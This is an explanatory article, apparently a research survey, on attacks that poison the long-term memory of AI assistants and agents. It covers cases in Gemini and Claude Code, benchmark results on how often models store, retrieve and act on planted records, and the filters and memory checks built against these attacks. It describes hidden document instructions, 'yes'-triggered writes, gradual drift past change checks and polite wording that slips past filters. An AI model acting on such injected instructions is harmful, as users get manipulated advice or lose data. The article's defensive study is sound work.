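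Google rated both the probability and the impact of the attack on Gemini's long-term memory as low, according to a statement quoted in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*. Its reasons were that the attacker had to trick someone into summarising a malicious document and that a memory had limited effect on a session. Gemini also notifies users of each new memory, which gives them a chance to delete a false one, although a user who dismisses the notification may not think of it again.

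Google had responded to an earlier attack on Gemini in much the same way as OpenAI. Techzine reports that Google restricted the display of links, which closed the known way of getting data out, but took no further steps against the underlying injection.

In the better-known work on Gemini, *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) put instructions in the titles of calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events, and followed the instructions in it when the user then said "thanks". On the researchers' own accounts and devices, Gemini deleted calendar events, opened the windows of a flat and streamed video of the user through Zoom.

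This paper adds little on saved memories, though people often cite it as evidence about memory poisoning. The abstract lists memory poisoning among the classes of attack demonstrated, but the researchers explain in the relevant section that they left it out because an earlier blog post had already shown it.

The paper's most quoted number, 73 per cent, is the share of threats that the researchers rated as high to critical, and some accounts misreport it as a success rate. The rating combines likelihood with impact. For likelihood, the researchers averaged six scores from 0 to 3, covering the equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user interaction that an attack needs. By the paper's description, most of the attacks score

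$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6}=2.5$$

which is just above the threshold of 2.4 for "very likely". The final ratings were:

| Rating | Number of threats | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | Opening windows, stealing emails |
| Very high | 2 | Phishing |
| High | 4 | Switching on a boiler |
| Medium | 3 | Deleting calendar events |
| Low | 1 | False information through saved memory |

That makes ten of 14, or 71 per cent, so the headline figure doesn't quite match the list either. The low risk rating for saved memory is also doubtful. Its impact is described as minor in the text but negligible in the table, and under the paper's own scheme a very likely attack with minor impact would be a medium risk. The scheme also rates one outcome at a time, which suits an attack that opens a window better than one that saves a false memory, because a false memory can affect any number of later answers.

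Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Before they published, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers to detect injected instructions. The researchers estimate that a set of protections they propose would lower the likelihood score to 7/6, or about 1.2, which counts as "unlikely". They did not test this estimate by attacking a protected version.

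The invitations do persist in the calendar, but Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that such an attack takes effect only when the assistant retrieves the event. The calendar works like a memory store that anyone with the user's email address may be able to write to, depending on the user's settings. Deleting the event removes the instruction, but the false memory in Rehberger's attack would remain even if the document were deleted.

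### Claude Code: from an installed package to every project

Cisco researchers developed MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code's memory files. It begins when a developer asks Claude Code to set up a software project from an untrusted source. The agent offers to install the project's required packages, and the developer agrees. One package runs a script during installation, as many legitimate packages do, and the script overwrites the memory files of every project on the computer.

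The script also changed two settings. One inserted the attacker's text before every prompt, and the other switched memory loading back on if the user had turned it off. The poisoning therefore survived new sessions and restarts.

Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin each answer with a fixed phrase, and Claude Code complied on every prompt. They then planted false security rules. When they asked where to keep a secret access key, the agent recommended a source file shared by the whole team, advised against the safer options and gave no warning. Cisco presents this as a demonstration and doesn't report how often the attack worked.

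In version 2.1.50, Anthropic took user memories out of the system prompt, which lowered the authority of a poisoned file but did not stop a script from writing one. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats a computer's user, and scripts that run in the user's name, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

A good argument for that position is that hostile code running on the victim's machine is already a serious risk, as with MemoryGraft. A poisoned memory adds bad advice that looks like the project's own rules and may remain after the developer removes the package.

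*Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Help Net Security's interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, credits MemoryTrap in its introduction with showing that one poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and subagents (helper programs that an agent starts for part of a task). But Cisco's account shows a poisoned memory spreading across one user's projects and sessions, and mentions colleagues only as people who might pick up insecure practices from the agent.

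### A mem0 server without a login

In version 1.0.0 of the mem0 server, the software behind the Mem0 memory system, anyone who could reach the server over a network could add records without logging in or deceiving a model. MITRE's *CVE-2026-31245* (2026), the official entry in the public list of software vulnerabilities, attributes this flaw to missing authentication and authorisation. These are ordinary programming mistakes, normally fixed by requiring a login and checking what each user may write.

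The entry rates the severity as medium, at 5.3 out of 10. That score reflects a low impact on data integrity and none on confidentiality. It does not include what an agent might later do with a false record, which depends on the application. AgentPoison assumed that the attacker could write to the store, and this flaw would have made that possible.

A second flaw in the same version let anyone delete records, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-31244* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities. The two flaws are worse together because legitimate records about the same subject weakened the MINJA attack, and an attacker could delete those records before adding a false one.

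On 13 May 2026, the day after the flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of it. OSV's *CVE-2026-31245* (2026) lists only version 1.0.0 as affected.

### How OWASP and MITRE classify these attacks

Two widely used catalogues now have entries for memory poisoning. One is ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, which is run by MITRE, the non-profit that assigned the vulnerability numbers above. Microsoft files the summary buttons under three techniques. It classifies the click under "malicious link", a technique from MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks. It classifies the prefilled request as prompt injection (AML.T0051) and the stored preference as the memory variety of AI agent context poisoning (AML.T0080.000). Microsoft and Help Net Security also use "Memory Poisoning" as the name of the broader category, AML.T0080.

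OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists the risk as ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning. The entry's co-lead, who also worked on Cisco's Claude Code research, describes the common problem as an agent carrying untrusted input forward. The category therefore covers false records in a database as well as other context that an agent keeps and reuses.

These labels give security teams common terms for an attack, but they are not evidence that attackers use it. ATLAS includes Rehberger's work on ChatGPT as a case study, and PromptRiskDB's copy of that entry, *Hacking ChatGPT's Memories with Prompt Injection*, is tagged "Exercise".

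### How much real use there is

Security companies often list the products that researchers have attacked. Forcepoint, for example, names ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. Such a list shows that the attack is possible in more than one company's design, but it is little help in estimating how many users have a false memory.

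Reviews that mix demonstrations with incidents have the same limitation. Brodt and colleagues analyse 36 prominent studies and real-world incidents and treat memory poisoning as the stage at which an attack becomes persistent. Their abstract says at least 21 attacks went through four or more stages of their model, while the introduction says at least 15. Because the review includes demonstrations, neither figure is a count of attacks by criminals.

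In November 2026, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, said that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly and that most known cases are researchers' demonstrations (O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). This is compatible with Microsoft's findings if "attackers" means criminals or spies, because the 31 companies were trying to win customers. But memory poisoning is not purely theoretical, since those companies secretly tried to change what other people's assistants remember.

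Memory poisoning could also be more common in practice than the recorded cases suggest. The summary buttons are unusually easy to detect because the instruction is in the link, and Microsoft can search the links in email. Searching links would not find an instruction hidden in a document. Microsoft also searched only email for its count, although the buttons are on websites.

Real attempts appear to be well documented, at least for marketing, but actual harm does not. The companies that run the assistants could learn more by checking how many saved memories list one of those 31 businesses as a trusted source. Microsoft's report doesn't include this number, even for Copilot.

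## False memories that stay unused until a later conversation

The summary buttons show that companies try to plant memories, but not how often a planted memory changes a later answer. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured this for six language models in *Hidden in Memory*. In the attack, which they call sleeper memory poisoning, a user asks an assistant about a document that an attacker has written or altered. Text in the document leads the assistant to store an invented fact about the user. The false memory has no effect until the assistant retrieves it in a later conversation, when the document is no longer in the context window.

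As in the earlier hotel web page example, Marta's own assistant would write the record, so this attack, unlike MINJA, also works on a private memory store.

### Documents, false memories and two ways of writing

The attacker in these tests could not see the model's system prompt or the user's stored memories, and took no part in later conversations. The researchers paired false memories with 700 documents, including news articles, court decisions, source code, emails and web pages. Of the false memories, 500 were about the user's opinions, brand preferences or personal circumstances, such as support for a flat tax or a large credit card debt. The other 200 were meant to change what an agent does, for example by making it leave a liability clause out of job offers or send data to an outside address. In half of the cases, the assistant already had ordinary memories about the user.

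All 700 pairs used the same attack wording, with only the false memory changed. To find this wording, the researchers used one language model to generate candidates, tested them on a smaller model, and had a critic model examine the failures and suggest changes. They then chose the final version in trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For comparison, they tested an older attack that puts the false memory into an invented user review.

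The study compared two designs for writing to memory. In one, the assistant calls a memory tool itself, as ChatGPT does. In the other, a separate memory manager reads the conversation and selects what to store, as Mem0 does. A write counted as successful only if a judge model found that the record kept the attacker's meaning.

### What the assistants stored

The table shows the percentage of false memories that each model or its memory manager stored.

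| Model | Opinions and facts, assistant writes | Opinions and facts, manager writes | Actions, assistant writes | Actions, manager writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

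The search for better wording mattered most for the GPT models. With the invented review, GPT-5.5 stored 4.2 per cent of the false opinions and facts, while DeepSeek stored 79.0 per cent.

Using a separate manager lowered the rate in every row of the table. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that false content is then stored only if the assistant includes it in its reply and the manager selects it for storage. Changing only the manager's model changed the rate by a factor of 2.6.

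Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack best and was the most likely to warn the user. In 42 per cent of the cases where it stored no false opinion or fact, it openly refused, often explaining that the document contained a hidden instruction. The other models usually answered the question and ignored the instruction. In some examples, the internal reasoning of GPT-5.5 and Kimi identified the attack, but their answers didn't mention it. Ignoring the instruction without warning the user keeps the false record out of memory, but the user may give the same document to another assistant that stores it.

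These rates depend on both the model and the product around it. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and the memory tool in the style of Claude or Gemini. Some of these set-ups were based on leaked or reconstructed system prompts, so they only approximate the real products.

The researchers also tried the attack by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers had picked these cases from attacks that had already succeeded, which is why Claude's result looks inconsistent with the table. The test shows that successful attacks carry over to real products, but it doesn't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

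### Whether a later request retrieves the record

To study the later stages, the researchers took 200 false memories of each kind and started new conversations. They checked whether the opinions and facts came up in chats of three to six turns, and tested the action memories on tasks in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Half of the requests were related to the false memory.

In the main tests, a small language model read all the stored memories and picked the useful ones. For related requests, it picked the false memory 90 to 98 per cent of the time. For unrelated requests, it picked false opinions and facts 3 to 8 per cent of the time and action memories 13 to 18 per cent.

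An embedding search over 40 to 60 memories was less selective. When it returned 15 records, they included a false opinion or fact for 34 to 44 per cent of unrelated requests. Choosing 15 records at random would include it 25 to 38 per cent of the time. Returning only five records lowered the search's rate to between 3 and 6 per cent. But the search returned the false action memories almost every time, even for unrelated requests and when it returned only five records. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to how closely those memories resemble the requests people give agents. A store of several thousand records would contain more genuine memories that the search could return instead.

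Some products put every stored memory into the prompt instead of searching for relevant ones. Retrieval is then certain, so the outcome depends only on the other two stages.

### Whether the assistant acts on it

The researchers measured use by placing the false memory directly in the prompt, so they tested every model on the same number of cases, even if it had refused to store most of the memories itself. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the memory influenced the answer or the agent performed or attempted the attacker's action.

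| Model | Opinions and facts, related request | Opinions and facts, unrelated | Actions, related request | Actions, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 0 | 79 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42 | 0 | 83 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85 | 6 | 80 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78 | 5 | 82 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 | 5 | 89 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 | 2 | 60 | 6 |

According to the paper's abstract, retrieved memories caused the attacker's intended actions in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations. That range covers only related requests. With unrelated requests included, it is 33 to 53 per cent. The introduction calls the 60 to 89 per cent a retrieval rate, but the results show that it measures how often retrieved memories were used.

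An agent is most likely to follow a false memory that looks like helpful background. An assistant is supposed to consider a user's preferences when helping to book a trip, so an invented preference fits the task. The results also varied by type of work, with agents following the false memory in 27 of 30 server administration tasks but only 5 of 54 social media tasks.

Agents can often act on the kinds of memories that are hardest to plant. With a separate manager, and averaged over both attacks, GPT-5.5 stored 7.8 per cent of memories meant to leak data and 35.0 per cent of those meant to sabotage the user's work. Once the memory was in the prompt, GPT-5.5 acted on 51.1 per cent of the data-leak memories and 42.0 per cent of the sabotage memories. The write rate for one kind of memory therefore can't be combined with the use rate for another.

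### Multiplying the three stages

For the whole attack to work, the assistant has to write the record, retrieve it later and act on it:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{write})\times P(\text{retrieve}\mid\text{write})\times P(\text{act}\mid\text{write and retrieve})$$

Pulipaka and colleagues measured all three factors on the same cases for five of the models. These are the results for action memories and related requests, with a language model picking the memories:

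| Model | Written | Retrieved, if written | Acted on, if retrieved | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 100% | 100% | 3% |

Claude acted on every false memory that it had written and retrieved, but there were only three in 100 cases, so its use rate is almost no guide to how often the whole attack would succeed. For false opinions and facts, the whole attack succeeded in 41 to 74 per cent of related conversations, and in 52 per cent for Claude.

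Most of a user's later requests will have nothing to do with the false memory. For unrelated requests, the attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 per cent of cases. If we assume that one request in ten is related, which is an invented value, the average over all later requests is

$$0.1\times 65\%+0.9\times 2\%=8.3\%$$

Even this figure applies only to people who have given the assistant the attacker's document. Nobody has measured how many do.

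### Repeated chances and the effect of an expiry date

A low rate per session can still add up because the record gets another chance each time. If a stored record takes effect with probability $p$ in each session, independently of the others, the chance that it does so at least once in $n$ sessions is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.05$ and $n=20$, this is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. On average, the record takes effect once in those 20 sessions.

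The assistant writes the false memory only once, so the write probability should not be raised to the power of the number of sessions. If the assistant stores the memory 79 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one effect in 20 sessions is 0.79 × 0.64, or 51 per cent. If it stores the memory only 3 per cent of the time, the chance is about 2 per cent and can never exceed 3 per cent, however many sessions follow. A low write rate therefore permanently limits the risk from that document, but each new document adds its own risk.

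An expiry date limits $n$. How much this helps depends on how often the person uses the assistant. The table again assumes a 5 per cent chance per session.

| Record expires after | Two sessions a month | One a week | One a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10% | 19% | 79% |
| 90 days | 26% | 49% | 99% |
| 1 year | 71% | 93% | almost 100% |

A 30-day expiry would protect Marta fairly well if she opens her travel assistant twice a month, but someone who uses an assistant every day would probably still be affected before the record expired. Expiring a record after a set number of sessions would treat both users alike.

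### Following one false record through many tasks

*MemoryDojo* provides measured sequences of sessions to compare with this calculation. It tests five memory systems (A-Mem, Letta, Mem0, Graphiti and Memora), whereas earlier benchmarks, such as MPBench, mostly kept the memory system fixed. Graphiti stores a graph of facts, and Memora links extracted facts to the conversations they came from.

The benchmark has 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Each task runs in a new session, and the agent can recall earlier tasks only through its memory. In the standard test, the attacker's text appears once, in a tool result during the first session. The attacker might want the agent to recommend a particular hotel or transfer ten dollars to a certain account. All later tasks and tool results are clean.

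In 93 of the sequences, every task belongs to the same area of work. The researchers ran these with GPT-5.6 Luna, using both plain attack texts and versions that another model had improved for each memory system. The table gives the results for the improved versions.

| Memory system | Acted on in the first session | Retrieved in later sessions | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected after the first session |
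|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 19.4% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |

With the plain texts, between 8 and 21 per cent of later tasks were affected.

All five systems stored some trace of the attack in most runs, although the benchmark also counts fragments that preserve only part of the attack's meaning. What the agent later received depended on the system's design. A-Mem stores whole sessions as notes and returns them to the agent. Graphiti also kept the original text, but its search returned only extracted facts. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, those facts omitted the attacker's instruction.

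How frequently a poisoned memory was retrieved was often a poor predictor of harm. Letta retrieved the poisoned memory in every later session when the agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, but the memory affected only 15 per cent of the tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Letta retrieved it less often, but the agent followed it about three times as often.

The results also contradict the persistence formula's assumption that each later task is affected independently. If every later task in the Letta runs had an independent 46.3 per cent chance of being affected, about 95 per cent of the sequences would contain at least one affected task, but only 50.5 per cent did. In those sequences, the poison affected seven tasks on average. This fits Letta's design, because anything that reaches its core memory is in every later prompt.

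### Whether the effect grows or fades

Another 31 sequences mix all four areas of work and run for up to 60 sessions. In A-Mem, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora, the share of affected tasks fell as more sessions passed. In Letta it stayed at about 15 per cent, even when the attack was more than 30 sessions earlier.

The poison did less harm in mixed sequences partly because the subject changed. With A-Mem, it affected 22.3 per cent of later tasks in the area it targeted and 3.5 per cent in other areas. A-Mem still retrieved it in 66 per cent of the sessions on other subjects, so it usually had no effect there even when retrieved. *Hidden in Memory* found the same difference between related and unrelated requests.

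To test a store that was already in use, the researchers loaded about 48 ordinary conversations into memory before running the mixed sequences again.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, store empty at the start | Later tasks affected, with earlier conversations | Sequences affected, store empty at the start | Sequences affected, with earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60.5% | 45.2% |
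| A-Mem | 8.2% | 4.7% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0% | 37.9% | 0% |

Letta had the highest share of affected tasks when it started with an empty store, but no affected tasks when it started with existing memories. *MemoryDojo* suggests that the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory and how it summarised new information. Tests that start with an empty store can therefore rank memory systems in the wrong order for people who have used an assistant for months.

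About 5.3 per cent of Memora's later tasks were affected, close to the 5 per cent chance per session in the earlier example. Each sequence had 21 later tasks on average. If tasks were affected independently, about 59 per cent of the sequences, given their actual lengths, would be expected to have at least one affected task, but the measured figure was 45 per cent. The formula is still a useful rough guide at low rates, but it overstates how many users would be affected when the effects cluster in a few memories.

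So the risk per task usually falls, while the total number of affected tasks keeps rising. The number of poisoned records can also rise, because an agent that follows the false instruction may store its action as a new record, which then looks like a precedent. In the single-area tests with improved attack texts, 37 to 63 per cent of the sessions that retrieved poisoned records retrieved at least one that an agent had stored this way, depending on the system.

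These copies make an expiry date less effective because each copy's lifetime starts when the agent writes it. Suppose a record lasts for $n$ sessions, has a 5 per cent chance of taking effect in each, and leaves one copy every time it does, so that it produces $0.05n$ copies on average. With a lifetime of 30 sessions, that is 1.5 copies per record, so the false memory could survive indefinitely even though each record expires on time. With a lifetime of fewer than 20 sessions, it would eventually die out. The system could stop copies from extending the false memory's life by giving each one the expiry date of the record it came from, but it would have to track which record that was.

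### Results on systems the attacker did not prepare for

Both studies may have chosen unusually vulnerable systems. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well attacks work across different systems by combining four memory systems with three agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. The user's store held 1,000 ordinary memories, including the correct answers to the test questions.

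When the researchers repeated the method from *Hidden in Memory* on these 12 combinations with GPT-5.4, on average the agents stored the attacker's meaning in 40.6 per cent of cases and the whole attack succeeded in 35.7 per cent. These rates are lower than most of the original results, but the memory systems and false facts were different, and the researchers were testing the method as a competitor to their own. Without an attack, the agents gave the answer the attacker wanted in only 0.35 per cent of cases, so chance explains very little of the effect.

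The researchers' own method refines the attack text on three local systems before using it elsewhere. The whole attack succeeded in 71 to 73 per cent of cases on those three systems, and in 58 to 64 per cent on combinations where the memory system, framework and models were all different. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which product will read the document, although all the tested systems were open-source or built by the researchers.

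The attack's success rate fell from 71–76 per cent when the tool result contained one item to 47–52 per cent when it contained ten, mostly because the agent stored the false information less often. An agent that reads a page of search results is therefore harder to attack than one that opens a single link.

The study also shows why the stages have to be measured on the same cases. For the *Hidden in Memory* method, it reports an average retrieval rate of 80.5 per cent, which includes stored records that lost the attacker's meaning. Multiplying this by the write rate of 40.6 per cent gives 32.7 per cent, already below the 35.7 per cent measured for the whole attack, so records that kept the meaning must have been retrieved more often than average.

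### What tests of a single step miss

Testing only the first session of the 93 Graphiti runs would have found 4 successful attacks, but the poison affected at least one later task in 28 runs. In all five memory systems, the improved attack texts affected a larger share of later tasks than of first sessions. The first session can look safe because the agent is working on its own task and the attacker's text doesn't fit that task.

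Testing only the later session skips the step where the assistant writes the false record. The record is missing if the session starts with an empty memory, and if the tester inserts it by hand, as in the use tests on Claude, the result doesn't account for the chance that the assistant would have refused to write it. To measure a delayed effect, the tester has to keep the same store from the write to the action and run enough sessions in between for other memories to compete with the false one.

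Slow drift is harder to detect because no single step has to look wrong. Suppose Marta's assistant remembers that she pays up to 100 euros a night for a hotel, and each of a series of misleading booking confirmations leads it to raise the remembered limit by 5 per cent. A check that flags any change above 10 per cent would pass every update. After 15 of them, the limit would be

$$100\times 1.05^{15}\approx 208\text{ euros}$$

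To detect that the limit had doubled, a test would have to compare the latest record with the original. That would be impossible if the memory system had overwritten the original. An add-only system, such as the current version of Mem0, would still hold the first limit, but someone would have to look for it.

Neither *Hidden in Memory* nor *MemoryDojo* measures this kind of attack. The first uses one hostile document per session, and the second inserts one hostile text per sequence. Pulipaka and colleagues expect that repeated exposure could make the attack more successful or longer lasting, and *MemoryDojo* leaves multiple insertions to future work.

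## Checks on memory writes, and what they cost

Most of the attacks described so far would fail if the agent never stored the false record. Dash and colleagues used MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks, to measure how often agents store such records. They tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B with their default memory settings.

### Agents that write more freely are easier to poison

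The attacks exploit the four channels through which an agent writes to memory: an explicit instruction, a standing policy, a summary or a newly learned skill. Dash and colleagues list nine structural weaknesses that leave these channels open:

- The model doesn't reliably separate instructions from data, and it can't reliably tell which source a statement came from.
- Prompts often give vague rules such as "save relevant information", and summarising prompts don't distinguish trusted sources from untrusted ones.
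- In the surrounding software, all sources share one context window and nothing checks a record or a new skill before storage. An attacker can also make a document long enough to trigger summarising while the hostile text is still in the context. If the agent refines its own skills, it treats every step that ran without an error as validated, including a harmful one.

In MPBench, the attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's record, or a paraphrase of it, ended up in memory. The retrieval success rate (RSR) is the share of those successful writes that then affected the agent's response in a later session, so retrieval alone does not count. Averaged over the two agents, the attack success rate was 50.46 per cent and the RSR was 41.05 per cent, but the agents differed widely.

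| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used later, if stored | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used later, if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that takes effect when the user says "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact without a command | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
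| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a new skill | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates within each class and averaging the results gives an overall attack success rate of about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for HERMES.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how aggressively HERMES writes and reads memory. HERMES has a broader policy for what to keep, and it condenses its memory at only 2,200 characters, a limit that a hostile document can easily reach. It also puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw reads memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

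This is the most direct evidence that unrestricted writing makes poisoning easier, but it comes from two agents and one model. The agents differ in several settings, and the benchmark doesn't vary them one at a time. For email, Slack and web tasks, the hostile text arrived in a block labelled as untrusted instead of through a real tool call.

### Filters built for prompt injection

Dash and colleagues tested whether four existing prompt-injection filters would stop these attacks before they were written to memory. In the table, direct commands, conditional commands and repeated claims are grouped as attacks with a visible pattern. The other attacks look like ordinary content.

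| Filter | All attacks flagged | Harmless inputs flagged | Attacks with a visible pattern | Attacks without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more often than attacks. PromptArmor did best, but it uses a 70-billion-parameter model and still missed more than half of the attacks that had no visible pattern.

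Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is a burden when attacks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 inputs were attacks, a rate chosen for illustration, PromptArmor would catch about 68 of them and also flag about 1,000 harmless inputs.

Retraining on memory attacks seems to have helped two of the filters, although the researchers conclude that it brought no meaningful improvement. After retraining, PIGuard detected 46.7 per cent of attacks without a visible pattern, up from 18.3, and CommandSans flagged 8.7 per cent of harmless inputs, down from 45.0. Both still missed more than half of those attacks.

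Polite wording can get an email past some filters. Torres and colleagues wrote two versions of their GhostWriter emails. One gives orders, and the other describes a change and politely requests it. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85 per cent of the orders but only 6 per cent of the polite versions. DataFilter caught no emails of either kind.

### AM-Sentry: scoring records before and after storage

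To stop these emails, Torres and colleagues built AM-Sentry, which checks each record before the agent stores it and can check it again at retrieval. It has three storage policies. The loosest asks a language model whether the record will be useful. The middle policy has the model score four properties between 0 and 1, and ordinary code then computes

$$U=0.6u+0.4r,\qquad V=t\,(1-o)$$

Here $u$ is the record's usefulness, $r$ the reliability of the information, $t$ the type of record and $o$ how trustworthy its origin is. The code admits the record if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6.

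The scoring guide gives contact information a type score of 0.1 and an untrusted email an origin score of 0.2, so the email claiming that a colleague's address has changed has $V=0.1\times0.8=0.08$. If the model rates the address as essential but unreliable, $U=0.6$, and the code admits the record. An instruction from the same email would have $V=0.8$ and be rejected. The formula is therefore much better at stopping instructions than false facts, which may be why the middle policy still admitted at least 70 per cent of the poisoned records when it ran on GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

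Under the strictest policy, one model scores each record on seven properties, including the harm it could do and whether it contradicts other memories. A second model then checks for signs that the record manipulated the first. This policy admitted an average of 15 per cent of the poisoned records on three of the four models tested, but 77 per cent on the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the check at retrieval cut the success rate of the whole attack to below 12 per cent on average, or 20 per cent for Llama.

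The researchers measured the loss of usefulness with questions and tasks based on 32 emails and calendar events from an invented work week. For the memory system A-Mem, the F1 score (how closely answers matched a reference, from 0 to 1) fell by 0.01 to 0.04 under the strictest policy or with the retrieval check. The drop was smaller with DeepSeek. Llama blocked many legitimate records. The agent ExpeL tended to do worse as the policy got stricter.

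These are small losses for a large drop in attacks, but the attackers in the test didn't know about AM-Sentry. Torres and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the weights by intuition and that an attacker who knew about AM-Sentry might find ways around its checklist.

### One suspicious record and four controls

*Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan's post for the security company Forcepoint, gives an invented case that fits Marta's travel assistant well. The assistant reads a travel advisory whose hidden text names ABC Travel Support as the official emergency booking provider, and stores this as fact. When Marta's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant sends her to the attacker's company.

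**User confirmation.** The assistant could show Marta the record and its source before storing it. This would keep the assistant from storing anything without her knowledge, and she might well wonder why a web page is naming her official provider. It would also reveal when a "Summarize with AI" link tries to store a recommendation.

User confirmation fails if the record looks plausible or if Marta approves everything. An agent that writes 20 records a day would ask her 20 times a day, so a developer would probably have to limit the question to sensitive records. A casual "yes" in the conversation should not count as approval, because the conditional commands in MPBench use that reply to trigger a write. The software should instead show the exact record with a separate approval button. MPBench did not test such a button, so its results don't show how well one would work.

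**Provenance labels.** The system could store the record with the label "web page", so that it isn't mistaken for something Marta said. Software could then rank it lower or refuse to act on it. However, the label doesn't show whether the record is true. It would also be misleading for a record created through a summary button, because the button's request arrives as Marta's own message.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested labels in Aegis, a memory system he works on. He added three plainly worded false statements for each of 120 questions from LongMemEval. They made up 1.2 per cent of the store and lowered accuracy from 85 to 30 per cent. Aegis ranks records by a weighted sum of similarity and trust:

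$$\text{score}=w_s\cdot\text{similarity}+w_t\cdot\text{trust}$$

A trusted record therefore outranks a more similar untrusted one only if the difference in similarity is less than $(w_t/w_s)$ times the difference in trust. With the default weights, that margin was 0.175. The false statements' similarity to the questions was 0.32 higher than that of the trusted records, and the defence had no detectable effect.

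Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust. The penalty for an untrusted record became 0.245, while similarity could contribute at most 0.45, so the margin was 0.245/0.45, or about 0.54. In a store where most untrusted records were harmless, accuracy rose from 31.7 to 70.0 per cent. But when the correct evidence also came from untrusted sources, the search returned none of it and accuracy was 4.2 per cent, or 5 questions out of 120. Marta's booking confirmations reach her assistant by email, so this setting could hide them too. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of results for each level of trust instead of lowering scores, but he has not built this.

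Source labels can also get lost. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an agent rewrites a web page in its own words, which makes the resulting note look like the agent's own memory. A remedy in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) is to take the source from the platform's metadata rather than the summary's wording, and to check it again before the agent acts.

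**Risk scoring with quarantine.** Faizan proposes scoring each record for warning signs and holding back those with high scores. A new vendor adds 30 points, a sensitive category such as emergency contacts adds 20, and a conflict with an existing memory adds 40. If Marta's assistant already has a different official provider on file, the new record scores 90 and the assistant holds it until she decides. Without that earlier record, it scores 50.

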